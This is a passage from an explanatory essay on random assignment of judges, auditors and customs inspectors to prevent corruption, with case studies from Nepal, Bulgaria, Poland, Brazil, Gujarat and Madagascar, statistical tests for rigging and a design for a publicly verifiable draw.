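In July 2025 Raut proposed drawing the other four members by lot. *Supreme Court judges divided over constitutional bench dispute* (Dulal, 2025) counted ten justices against him and nine for him, so the Court was evenly split if Raut is included. Most of the senior justices preferred selection by seniority, which favoured them. *Justices divided over how to form Constitutional Bench* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that they took the proposal as a sign of distrust. Stern and colleagues ask more generally whether demanding a transparent draw disrespects the authority that runs it. They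 answer that a justice system is fragile if it depends on blind faith in whoever holds office. This is a good reason for a draw even if every senior justice is honest.

The bench did not sit for nearly two months, while about 400 cases were pending. On August 27 Raut abandoned the lottery and picked the members himself. He kept the most senior justice, Sapana Pradhan Malla, but passed over the next four in seniority.

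Under Sharma, who became chief justice in 2026, the exception has mattered more. Lawyers had petitioned against his appointment because he was only fourth in seniority. The Court's administration refused to register one petition, and a Constitutional Bench led by Sharma upheld the refusal, according to Setopati. Whoever chooses the type of bench can take a case out of the lottery, and in August the justices disagreed over that choice in a case about an asset investigation. Two justices had sent the case to a full bench of three, which would be drawn by lot, but court officials recommended the Constitutional Bench, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Full or constitutional Supreme Court split over bench for asset probe case* (2026).

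By late October 2026 a dispute over membership had again stopped the Constitutional Bench from working, according to UA.News' *Nepal fails to form Supreme Court constitutional bench*, which relayed a Kathmandu Post report. By then most justices favoured a lottery. The other benches, which were drawn by lot, kept working.

### Predicting, influencing and checking

| | Germany | India's Supreme Court | Nepal's Supreme Court |
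|---|---|---|---|
| Who can predict the judges | Anyone who reads the plan, often months ahead | The chief justice, and others as far as the published roster allows | Nobody before the morning draw, except for the Constitutional Bench |
| Who can influence the choice | The presidium through general rules, and parties through labelling or timing | The chief justice | Officials who list and classify cases, justices who stay out of the draw, and the chief justice for the Constitutional Bench |
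| Who can check it afterwards | Any party, using the plan and the file | Outsiders can compare routine cases with the roster, but not check why he chose a special bench | Those who watched the draw, and others if the Court keeps a good record |

A court president who wanted to steer one sensitive case to particular judges could do so most easily in India, where he could name the bench himself. In Nepal he would have to get the case classified as constitutional, which lawyers may notice and contest, as they did in August. In Germany he would have to persuade the presidium to adopt a general rule that covered the case, and the rule would reassign other cases too.

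Litigants trying to steer a case would have the best chance in Germany, because they can study the assignment plan before filing. Nepal's draw gives them less information to exploit. It is also harder to rig secretly than court software, which insiders in other countries have manipulated, because it takes place in front of the justices. But a losing party who was not in the room cannot reconstruct the draw, while a German party can reapply the plan to check the assignment. A court could get most of both advantages by publishing a plan that fixes which judges are eligible for each kind of case, drawing among them in public, and keeping a record of the draw in the case file.

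## Court lotteries run by software in Bulgaria, Poland and Brazil

Bulgaria's courts, Poland's courts and Brazil's Supreme Court all use software to assign cases by lot. Outsiders can't watch such a draw, so they have to trust whoever runs it. After two scandals at the Sofia City Court in 2014, inspectors confirmed that people could get around the court's program, LawChoice. Poland's justice ministry ran a national lottery for more than three years before it disclosed the algorithm. Statisticians who tested almost ten years of assignments at Brazil's Supreme Court found unequal chances, but they could not tell whether anyone had rigged a draw. A court can remove much of this doubt by publishing enough for outsiders to repeat each draw.

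### How LawChoice chose a judge

Article 9 of Bulgaria's *Judiciary System Act* requires courts to assign cases by random electronic selection, in the order in which the cases arrive. The Supreme Judicial Council, which governs the country's judges and prosecutors, was responsible for carrying this out. At first each court used its own system, without common guidelines. The judicial inspectorate checked the courts but lacked the expertise to evaluate their software, according to the European Commission's *Bulgaria* (2016), a technical report on the country's judicial reforms.

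Courts that used LawChoice sorted their cases into groups of similar difficulty, then listed the judges for each group and gave each one a workload percentage. The program counted the cases each judge received and tried to even out the load, treating one case as four for a judge on a 25% workload. In its 2013 technical rules for version 4, the Supreme Judicial Council told users not to change the counts by hand, except when adding a new judge. A new judge's count had to start near the average, because otherwise he would receive a large share of the new cases until he caught up. A user who lowered an existing judge's count could have sent him extra cases in the same way.

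The program also had several options that departed from an ordinary draw. A user could:

- name one judge, or several among whom the program would draw
- exclude particular judges
- limit the draw to the judges on duty
- reject the result and draw again.

Courts need most of these options. For example, they have to exclude a judge who is related to a party, and they may have to return a refiled case to the judge who had it before. But each option also lets a dishonest user steer a case. In January 2016 the Sofia City Court had 22 panels for commercial cases. If all had equal chances, a user who wanted a particular panel would get it 4.5% of the time in an honest draw. Rejecting up to nine results would raise the chance to 37%, excluding 20 of the other panels would raise it to 50%, and naming the panel would make it certain.

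The program required users to type a legal reason for naming or excluding a judge or for rejecting a result, and it stored the reason. Version 4 also encrypted the files that affected the draw and sent a record of each assignment to the Council's server. These precautions were sensible, but a typed reason deters manipulation only if someone reads it and can compare it with the case.

### The missing record in Sofia

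In November 2014 the Council examined how the Sofia City Court had chosen a judge for the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank, Bulgaria's fourth-largest bank. The record of the initial selection had never reached the Council's server. The court blamed its Internet connection, but the Council found no evidence for this, according to *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*, a report by the national news agency BTA. Kalin Kalpakchiev, a member of the Council, said there were serious suspicions of manipulation.

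The technical rules make the gap harder to explain. Under version 4, a user had to press a button that sent the last record to the Council before going on to the next case. A transmission could still have failed, but the court should then have been able to produce evidence of the fault. If the court drew more than once, the missing record was the one outsiders most needed, since it would have shown the first result and any reason for rejecting it.

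The second scandal concerned the insolvency of subsidiaries of the drinks company Belvedere. In a television interview, the French ambassador questioned how the case had reached its judge. The Bulgarian Judges Association then demanded that the Council replace LawChoice immediately, as BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately* reports. Fifteen of the court's 122 judges called on its president and her deputies to resign, according to Novinite, a Bulgarian news site.

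The Council's inspection of the court found irregular assignments and uneven workloads, and confirmed that people could get around the random draw. Several checks in 2013 had produced similar findings. The court's new managers described more of the problems in a letter to the Council (Sofia City Court, 2016). Judicial assistants had been classifying the cases and running the draws, although the rules gave that job to the judges who headed the divisions. The court's own system administrators had no access to the program and did not know how it worked, so they could not look for tampering. According to the European Commission, an outside company managed the IT system without proper control by the court's staff.

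The paper records were also of little use. Staff had put a list of the day's assignments in each case file, but the list left out which option the user had chosen, the judges' workload percentages and how many cases each judge already had. A party who read the file could learn who the judge was, but not whether the program had chosen from 22 names or only one. The new managers replaced the daily lists with a separate record for each case, which includes this information and the reasons for any departure from an ordinary draw.

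Some irregularities occurred before anyone opened LawChoice. When a claimant asked the court to secure a future claim, for instance by freezing assets before a lawsuit, the law required staff to register the request on the day it arrived. They often registered it later, so it could reach a different duty judge. Truly random software would not have prevented this, because the delay had already changed which judges were available.

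The inspectors showed that manipulation was possible, and the missing record is suspicious, but neither proves that someone rigged the bank's case or Belvedere's. The poor records made it hard for investigators to prove anyone's guilt, and would have made it almost as hard for an honest official to prove his innocence.

### What replaced it and who answered for it

On October 1, 2015, the Council started a central system for all Bulgarian courts. Staff at each court log in with a personal electronic ID, and a server at the Council makes the draw. The system records every intervention under the user's name, and a public website shows the result immediately. These changes fixed several faults found in Sofia, but the central system could choose only the reporting judge, who leads the work on a case. In January 2016, the Sofia City Court was still using LawChoice to find substitutes for absent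 judges in some hearings.

Centralising the draw also meant that one weakness could affect every court. In April 2020 the Sofia City Prosecutor's Office (2020) opened an investigation after an audit found "multiple vulnerabilities" in the new system, some of which could allow unauthorised changes to the data. A user with access to one court could assign cases in another. The auditors also found suspicious activity from some IP addresses in the system's logs.

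Few people were held accountable for the failures of 2014. The Bulgarian Judges Association complained that the Council's report drew no clear conclusions about the responsibility of individual officials (BTA's *Union of Judges Demands More Detailed Check of Sofia City Court Performance*, 2015). The justice minister filed several motions for disciplinary proceedings and appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court when the Council rejected them. The Council did not open proceedings against the former president and one other judge until late 2015.

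By then the president had lost her position over separate charges that she had unlawfully approved surveillance warrants. The Council suspended her in February 2015, and she resigned within days, The Sofia Globe reported. The following January a trial court gave her a one-year suspended sentence. Prosecutors in that case could identify particular warrants she had approved, but nobody could show that she had altered a particular draw.

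### Poland's national lottery

Since January 2018 Poland's ordinary courts have assigned most cases through a national system run by the Ministry of Justice. The Law and Justice government that introduced it said a lottery would stop court presidents from choosing judges for sensitive cases and would spread work more evenly. Critics objected to the ministry running the draw because Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister at the time, was also the prosecutor general, so his ministry's system assigned the judges who heard his prosecutors' cases.

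The system draws judges separately for each category of case and weights the draw by their workload percentages. A court president with administrative duties, for example, may take fewer cases than a colleague. The percentages are reasonable, but whoever sets them also determines each judge's chance of getting a case. If ten judges all have a 100% workload, each has a 10% chance. If four of them drop to 25%, the chance for each of the other six rises to about 14%, without any change to the software.

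The ePaństwo Foundation, a Polish transparency group, asked the ministry for the algorithm. The ministry refused, arguing that it was technical information the public had no right to see. In May 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the algorithm was public information, and the ministry released a description of it later that year. The description helps outsiders understand how a draw should work, but to check a particular draw they would also need the program's code, the random numbers it used, and the list of judges and percentages at the time of the draw.

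In autumn 2025 Waldemar Żurek, the justice minister in a later government, used a regulation to limit the software lottery to one judge on each three-judge panel. The head of the court division assigns the other two. The ministry argued that drawing all three made panels hard to schedule and slowed cases. Opponents, including Law and Justice, replied that the change would bring back hand-picked panels and that a minister could not override the law on random assignment by regulation.

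The critics have a strong point, because two judges are a majority on a three-judge panel. Suppose a division has twelve judges, four of whom share the views of its head. If the software drew all three judges at random, those four would have a majority on about 24% of panels. If the head can choose two members, he can give those four a majority on every panel, whoever the software draws. The ministry's concern about scheduling is also legitimate, but a court could meet it by forming fixed panels of three before the year begins, as German courts do, and then drawing a whole panel for each case.

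### Testing the draw at Brazil's Supreme Court

Brazil's Supreme Court says that its software assigns cases at random and takes each justice's caseload into account, but it too keeps the code and the formula secret. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, tested the resulting assignments. They obtained the daily numbers of cases assigned to each of the Court's 11 seats between February 28, 2008, and July 10, 2017, and analyzed 625,498 cases from the 14 most common classes.

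One seat received 83,835 of these cases and another only 45,470. This difference alone is little proof of an unfair draw, because the Court's president takes no cases from the ordinary draw and a seat stays empty from one justice's retirement until the next appointment. The researchers therefore had to compare only the seats available on a given day and allow for the Court's claim that seats with fewer cases get a higher chance of the next one.

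They tested the hypothesis that seats with equal past shares of a class have equal chances of receiving a new case in it. Their method, multinomial logistic regression, estimates how the chances depend on those shares. It compares each seat *j* with a reference seat, numbered 1:

ln(*P*ⱼ / *P*₁) = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *P*ⱼ is seat *j*'s chance of getting the case, and *x*ⱼ is its share of all cases in that class since 2001. *b*ⱼ measures the effect of that share, and *a*ⱼ, which differs between classes, measures any advantage or disadvantage not due to the share. After fitting the model to the data, Marcondes and his colleagues set every seat's past share to 1/11 and calculated the chances. If the hypothesis were true, all the seats should have had equal chances.

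In 13 of the 14 classes of case, statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that every seat had an equal chance of being assigned a case. The exception was precautionary actions, which seek temporary protection. No seat had an estimated chance of 30% or more in any class, and in most classes the differences were too small to matter in practice. But in some, including direct challenges to the constitutionality of laws, certain seats had a clearly higher chance than others.

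This is not evidence of rigging, because the data did not show which cases had skipped the draw under the Court's related-case rule. A justice with one large dispute could properly receive hundreds of follow-up cases, and the model would treat them as if the software had favoured his seat. Marcondes and colleagues concluded that they could not call the process biased without further study.

### What statistics can miss

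A test like this can detect a preference for one judge that persists over thousands of cases, but not a single rigged case. Suppose ten judges should each receive 10% of 10,000 cases. Each judge's total should be near 1,000, but chance alone will typically move it up or down by about 30. Steering one important case to a chosen judge adds only one to his total, which would need to be about 90 cases too high before it looked clearly abnormal.

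With more data, the test also detects differences that hardly matter. The largest class in the Brazilian study had 229,036 cases. In a simple draw among ten judges, one who received 10.2% of them instead of 10% would stand out. A statistically clear result can therefore come from a harmless quirk in the software. The test also can't detect the rigging of a single case, even one that decides whether a bank survives.

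Programs that balance caseloads make rigging even harder to detect. If a LawChoice user assigned a large bank's insolvency to a chosen judge, the program would count that case and give the judge fewer cases later, so every judge would have the expected number by the end of the year. An auditor who looked only at totals could find an even distribution and wrongly take it as a sign that the assignments were honest.

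A better test is to compare the kinds of cases each judge receives. Assumpçao and Trecenti (2020), in *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians*, did this for small-claims courts in the state of São Paulo, which hear matters such as consumer complaints and debts. They collected 5,224 cases involving candidates for local office and checked whether some judges tended to get older politicians than other judges did. Random assignment should not depend on a politician's age, so a clear pattern would suggest that the assignment was not random.

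The researchers calculated the average age of the politicians before each judge and found that the middle half of those averages spanned 7.75 years. They then made 1,000 simulated datasets by randomly shuffling the cases among the judges of each court. In these simulations, a span as extreme as the real one had a probability of 7.2%. This was above their 5% threshold, so they did not reject random assignment.

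Assumpçao and Trecenti read this as support for random assignment, but the support is weak because each judge had only about ten cases. If politicians' ages have a standard deviation of ten years, the average of ten cases will typically be off by about three years by chance, which could hide a moderate pattern. The courts also had an average of 1.74 judges, so many had only one judge and no random assignment to test. Age is also a poor clue to corruption, since a mayor who got his case sent to a friendly judge might be any age. An auditor looking for that kind of rigging would do better to check which lawyers and judges are paired unusually often, as researchers did with brokers and customs inspectors in Madagascar.

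### A draw that outsiders can recompute

Courts could instead let people check each draw directly. When Bulgarian officials had to choose a judge to investigate the prosecutor general, they drew lots among 22 judges in front of journalists, according to Bulgarian National Radio's *Judges and prosecutors to conduct checks and investigate one another*. That works for a single important choice, but reporters won't attend thousands of routine draws a year. For those, a court would have to publish the following:

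- the program's code, or a rule simple enough to apply by hand
- proof that it fixed the random number, or "seed", before the cases arrived
- a complete list of the cases and eligible judges in the draw
- a log that nobody can alter without being noticed.

Suppose a court has ten judges, numbered 0 to 9. Each morning the court registry, the bar association and a university separately choose a random number from 0 to 9,999,999 and seal it in an envelope. At noon the court publishes the day's new cases in order of arrival and names any judge who has a conflict of interest. The three open their envelopes only after that, add the numbers and keep the last seven digits of the total. They read those digits from right to left and assign each case to the judge whose number comes next, skipping a digit if that judge has a conflict.

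On one day the numbers are 4,183,926, 7,050,318 and 2,667,451. The last seven digits of their sum, 13,901,695, are 3901695. Three cases have arrived, and Judge 9 once worked as a lawyer on Case B.

| Case | Digits read | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 |
| B | 9 (skipped for conflict), then 6 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Anyone with the published numbers and lists can repeat this check by hand, so a losing party who suspects manipulation doesn't need to trust the registry or hire a statistician. A busier court would need longer numbers, but the check would work the same way.

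The result is fair if at least one of the three chooses its number at random and keeps it secret, because adding a random number makes every seven-digit result equally likely, whatever the other two add up to. Stern and colleagues use this property to let parties who distrust one another run a draw together. In their example, five participants' numbers add up to 26,932,980, whose last seven digits give the result, 6,932,980.

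The envelopes prevent whoever chooses last from picking the judge. If the registry learned that the other two numbers added up to 9,717,769, it could send Case A to Judge 2 by choosing any number that ends in 3. Online, participants can replace the envelope with a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Each publishes the fingerprint first and the number later, and everyone checks that they match. A computer could very quickly try all ten million possible numbers against a fingerprint, so participants combine their number with a long random code before making the fingerprint. Stern and colleagues have published a free program that does all this.

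The timing of the lists matters just as much. If the registry could change the order of the cases after seeing the result, it could swap A and C to give Case A to Judge 1. It could also announce a late conflict for Judge 5, which would send Case A to Judge 9, or hold a case back until the next day's draw. Publishing the complete list before anyone opens an envelope prevents the first two tricks, and receipts showing the time of filing would let lawyers expose the third.

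To protect the log, the court can include the fingerprint of each day's record in the next day's record. Changing Monday's result later would change Monday's fingerprint, so it would no longer match the one stored on Tuesday. To hide the change, someone would have to rewrite every later record, and anyone who had kept a copy would notice. Numbering the records consecutively would make a missing one, such as the record of the first selection in the bank's case, obvious to everyone the same day.

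The last participant to open its envelope can still cheat. It can work out the result beforehand and, if it dislikes the judge, claim to have lost its number. If the court starts again, the participant gets a second draw, like a plaintiff who refiles a suit. If the court leaves out the missing number instead, the participant still gets to choose between two random results. The court could require a sealed backup copy to be left with someone else, though that person might leak it.

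Even if outsiders can recompute the draw, they also need to know who decided which judges were in it. In the example, a registry that wanted Judge 5 or Judge 6 could label Case A as a type that only those two judges hear, and the draw would still pass every check. To prevent this, the court would have to publish its rules for sorting cases and let the parties challenge the category before the envelopes are opened.

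## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and customs inspectors in Madagascar

Economists have studied how random assignment affects honesty among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat and customs inspectors in Madagascar. In Gujarat, random assignment was part of a package of reforms that cut false reports of compliance by about 80% and reduced pollution. In Madagascar, the rules already required inspectors at the main port to be assigned at random, but about 10% of import declarations went to inspectors whose assignment broke the rules. These assignments almost disappeared when an outside company took over the random selection, but within months customs staff found a way to keep some declarations out of it.

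### Auditors chosen by the plants

Since 1996 Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. Under the original system the plant chose the auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that this system rewarded a reputation for leniency with more clients.

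When the state's High Court created the system, it included some safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose certification. But plants still shopped around for auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

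### The experiment

In 2009 the researchers and the Board began a two-year experiment with all 473 plants that needed such audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
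- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges audited only a more polluting class of plant, so they had no clients to protect among the plants they rechecked. Near the end of the second year, they also rechecked some plants under the old system. Those plants' auditors did not know their work might be rechecked, and the Board never received the results.

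Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles in boiler smoke. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% over the limit. The auditors had apparently been inventing readings just low enough to pass. Much lower readings would also have passed, but they might have attracted attention.

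The next table covers all the air and water pollutants that the researchers compared. Its percentages are calculated from their regression estimates.

| Plants | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system, so the reduction did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

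### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary, so the size of the change depends on the pollutant. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre at plants that discharge without further treatment, which is twice the legal limit of 30. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

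The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were real, because the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants.

Hardly any more plants met the legal limits than before. The improvement came from the worst polluters, which cleaned up but often stayed over the limit. This fits the way the Board treated violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when they were over ten times the limit, so an accurate report was a serious threat only to very dirty plants. More honest auditors would have done little to reduce pollution if the Board had ignored their reports.

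### Why the lot cannot take all the credit

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, and accuracy pay was added in the second year, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues considered the sample too small to test the parts separately, and they had reasons to think some would fail on their own.

Random assignment removes an auditor's incentive to please plants to win their business, but it doesn't stop a plant from bribing the auditor it gets. Suppose a false report would save a plant 100,000 rupees. If nobody checks the auditor's readings, the plant can offer a bribe of 30,000 and both will gain. Now suppose a false report has a 20% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor future work worth 200,000 rupees. The auditor's expected loss is 40,000, so a bribe of 30,000 is no longer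 enough. The plant would still gain by offering 50,000, which may be one reason some false reports remained.

The fee matters too, because an auditor randomly assigned to a job that costs 40,000 rupees but pays only 24,000 has to lose money or skip some of the measurements. Raising the fee wouldn't solve this without rechecks, since a dishonest auditor could still skip measurements and keep the extra money. Even with rechecks, plants could rehire lenient auditors unless auditors were assigned at random.

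There is some evidence about the individual parts of the new system, though none comes from a separate experiment. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, the pollution levels that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those reported under the old one. The timing suggests that the pay made auditors more honest, but something else could have changed then. Auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that rechecks could happen there too.

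The experiment also didn't compare random assignment with other ways of taking the choice of auditor away from the plant, such as having an honest official assign auditors from a list. The researchers ran the draw themselves and had nothing to gain from helping a plant, so the results don't show how well random assignment works when plants can bribe the person who runs it.

### From the experiment to national rules

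Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The results might weaken after two years if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with auditors.

Gujarat's regulator reformed its audits in 2015 and required random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which supported the study, adds that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee. The experiment tested these two measures only in combination with rechecks, so its 80% reduction in false reports doesn't show what they would achieve by themselves.

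India's national government issued its own Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Registered auditors receive their audits by random allocation and can lose their registration for misconduct, according to a summary by TaxTMI, a legal information site. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* explains that a designated agency certifies the auditors and monitors their performance. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Madagascar's customs service found that such gaps are serious weaknesses in a system of random assignment.

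### Inspectors at the port of Toamasina

Madagascar collected 48% of its tax revenue through customs in 2019, and most of that came through the port of Toamasina. About 16 inspectors worked there at a time. They dealt mainly with customs brokers, who file declarations for importers. A broker may charge an importer a fixed price per container, taxes included, and keep whatever it doesn't have to pay the state.

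Customs inspectors in Madagascar earned about $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's income per head, and received 5% to 20% of the fines they imposed. But in a 2017 survey of inspectors across the country, only 23% thought their colleagues acted with integrity, and only 6% said the service punished unethical conduct. This supports the view of Duflo and colleagues that higher pay does little to make inspectors honest unless someone checks their work.

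When a broker registered a declaration, the customs software chose the inspector. It was supposed to pick the logged-in inspector with the fewest declarations waiting. This rule assigned declarations by workload rather than at random, but it should have had a similar effect. A fast inspector would get more declarations from every broker in about the same proportion, so no inspector should have received an unusual share of one broker's declarations. The port manager could move a declaration to another inspector, for example when the first was ill, and did so for 6% of declarations.

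Chalendard and colleagues looked for inspectors and brokers who were paired far more often than chance would explain. The simplest check would have been to compare each assignment with the inspectors' queues at the time, but the software kept no log of who was connected or exactly when it assigned each declaration.

### The excess-pair test

The test compares an inspector's share of a broker's declarations with that inspector's share of all declarations at the port over six months. Under the official rules, the two shares should be about equal. The difference between them is the "excess interaction share" for that inspector and broker.

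Suppose an inspector handles 10% of the port's declarations and a broker registers 200. The inspector should get about 20 of them. If each declaration has a 10% chance of reaching the inspector, the probability of getting exactly *x* out of *n* follows the binomial formula, with *p* as the chance for each one:

*P*(*x*) = [*n*! / (*x*!(*n* − *x*)!)] *p*^*x* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*)

The probability of 31 or more is just under 1%, so a total of 31 would be suspicious, but 27 would not. If the inspector actually handles 50, the share is 25% instead of 10%, an excess of 15 percentage points that chance can't plausibly explain. But if the inspector works fast enough to handle 25% of all the port's declarations, 50 is the number expected under the rules.

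The researchers had to estimate the 10% that this example treats as known, so they drew 1,000 plausible sets of shares for the inspectors and simulated 10,000 random assignments with each set. They counted a pair as suspicious only if its real total was above the 99th percentile of the simulated totals for at least 99% of the sets. This strictness matters because a plain 1% test would have flagged, by chance, about seven of the port's roughly 690 pairs of inspectors and brokers in a typical half-year.

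The researchers flagged 23 pairs in an average half-year. Between January 2015 and November 17, 2017, these pairs accounted for 4,661 of 45,058 declarations, or 10.3%. A second method, which adjusted for the day of the week and the kind of goods, gave a share of 10.1%.

The test flagged almost no declarations where people had little reason to cheat. It flagged none for tax-exempt goods and 1% for goods from trusted importers, which inspectors did not examine.

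A flagged pair includes some innocent declarations. In the example, about 20 of the 50 would have reached the inspector anyway, but the test can't identify which ones, so it may overstate the number of rigged assignments. The test can also miss corruption. If every inspector at the port took bribes on the same terms, brokers would have no reason to care which one they got, and the assignments would look random.

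Unlike the court tests that compare only judges' totals, the pair test can detect when an inspector gets 30 extra declarations from one broker and 30 fewer from others.

### Riskier goods and gentler inspections

A strange pattern of assignments doesn't prove corruption, so Chalendard and colleagues also examined the contents of the declarations and how inspectors handled them. Declarations with a higher excess share had higher tax rates and risk scores, and listed lower prices for the same kinds of goods. Half of the declarations in flagged pairs could each have brought in more than $20,000 in tax, compared with a quarter of the others.

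Inspectors paid less attention to these goods, although riskier goods should get more. For every 10 points of excess share, they finished about 20%, or roughly four hours, sooner. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to record fraud, a large difference given that they recorded it in only 8% of all declarations, and they raised the declared values and taxes by less. These comparisons accounted for differences among inspectors, brokers, goods and countries of origin.

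The software made most of the irregular assignments. Its initial choices placed 9.9% of declarations in flagged pairs, and the port manager's changes raised the figure to 10.3%. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the system's administrator account several times a day, although administrators normally need it only a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the IT director's office, although the director had no obvious reason to receive visitors. When the researchers showed the port manager their early results, he acknowledged that manipulation was common.

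Chalendard and colleagues conclude that brokers probably bribed IT staff or the port manager to get their preferred inspectors, and that those inspectors shared in the tax savings. They never observed a bribe, so they had to infer the bribes from the assignments, the inspectors' conduct and what people told them, and to rule out other explanations. Their data can't show who received how much.

| Other explanation | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
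|---|---|---|
| Inspectors trust brokers they know well | Allowed for how many declarations the pair had handled in the previous half-year | The gentler treatment remained |
| Busy inspectors rush their work | Allowed for each inspector's monthly workload | Almost no change |
| Unusual pairings occur at night or on weekends | Left out declarations registered outside business hours | Almost no change |
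| Inspectors favour certain importers, not brokers | Compared declarations from the same importer | The gentler treatment remained |
| A few inspectors account for the whole pattern | Left out the three most involved inspectors in each half-year | Slightly weaker, but still present |
| Staff send goods to inspectors who know little about them | Compared how the same inspector treated the same product | Declared prices were still lower, and inspectors raised them less |

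A further test of the importer explanation added a measure of how often inspectors met particular importers, which cut the sample to less than a quarter of its original size. Inspectors still cleared declarations faster when they met the broker unusually often, but the link to lost revenue was no longer statistically clear, possibly because the sample was smaller.

The favourable treatment was also strongest where taxes were highest, as one would expect if people were paying to avoid tax. This pattern is hard to explain by familiarity or fatigue.

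### The cost and the inspectors who looked productive

The average declaration in a flagged pair brought in $11,423 in tax. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that without the scheme it would have brought in another $2,962, or 26% more, and that total tax collected at the port would have been about 3% higher. These estimates are approximate because they are based on the prices that exporting countries recorded for similar goods. They also exclude bribes paid to inspectors whom the software had assigned properly.

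A few inspectors and brokers accounted for most of the losses. In a typical half-year, the top inspector was responsible for a third of the losses, and the top two for 55%. Five brokers accounted for more than 70%. Inspectors who had been at the port longer were more likely than newcomers to be in flagged pairs, which suggests that the scheme depended on personal relationships.

The customs service may have missed the corruption because the most corrupt inspectors seemed to be among its best. The inspector with the largest losses collected about $6.5 million in a half-year, compared with an average of $4.8 million. Manipulated assignments gave these inspectors so many valuable declarations that they collected more than their colleagues, even after letting brokers underpay.

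Suppose a large declaration owes $30,000 in tax and a small one owes $5,000. An honest inspector who is assigned two large and eight small declarations collects $100,000. A corrupt inspector manages to get five of each, and collects the full tax on the small ones but only $22,500 on each large one. That brings in $137,500, so the corrupt inspector appears 37.5% more productive despite costing the state $37,500. Toamasina's inspectors could earn bonuses of up to $1,000 a quarter for speed, fraud detection and revenue, so the customs service may have rewarded some of its corrupt inspectors.

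Honest random assignment would have given the inspectors comparable work and exposed the corrupt ones as those who collected least from valuable goods.

### An outside company takes over the draw

After seeing an early version of the study, the director general of customs punished several inspectors or pressed them to retire, and suspended the head of the IT department. On November 18, 2017, he gave the job of assigning inspectors to GasyNet, a company that already helped customs with risk analysis. GasyNet used its own software to assign declarations at random to the inspectors on duty.

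The share of declarations in flagged pairs fell almost to zero, and tax revenue per declaration rose in the first few months. The extra revenue can't all be attributed to the new draw, since the punishments might have frightened other inspectors into behaving better. But the sudden end of the unusual pairings is strong evidence that they had come from manipulation rather than from brokers' and inspectors' ordinary schedules.

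About four months later the unusual pairings returned. GasyNet's software was still drawing inspectors fairly, but it didn't receive every declaration. IT staff had found that they could temporarily switch off the automatic notice to GasyNet of each new declaration. Any declaration registered during that time stayed with customs, where staff could send it to a chosen inspector.

In the year after the change, customs withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%) from the draw. Some belonged to brokers who had no part in the scheme and happened to register while the message was off. Only 36% of the withheld declarations were in flagged pairs. But withheld declarations had higher taxes and risk scores on average, and they tended to go to the same inspectors their brokers had met too often before GasyNet took over.

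The declarations that did reach GasyNet showed almost no unusual pairings of brokers and inspectors, except during a period when strikes left fewer inspectors at work. When such pairings occurred by chance, the inspector did not clear the goods faster or overlook more fraud. Inspectors gave favourable treatment only to withheld declarations from brokers they were paired with unusually often.

Withholding a small share of the declarations was enough to bring back much of the tax loss. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that the port would have collected 2.6% more tax that year without the new manipulation, compared with 3% more before the reform. By their estimate, the state should have received more than twice what it did on withheld declarations that also belonged to flagged pairs. The researchers call these estimates crude, but someone who can keep the most valuable declarations out of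 the lottery clearly doesn't need to control all of it.

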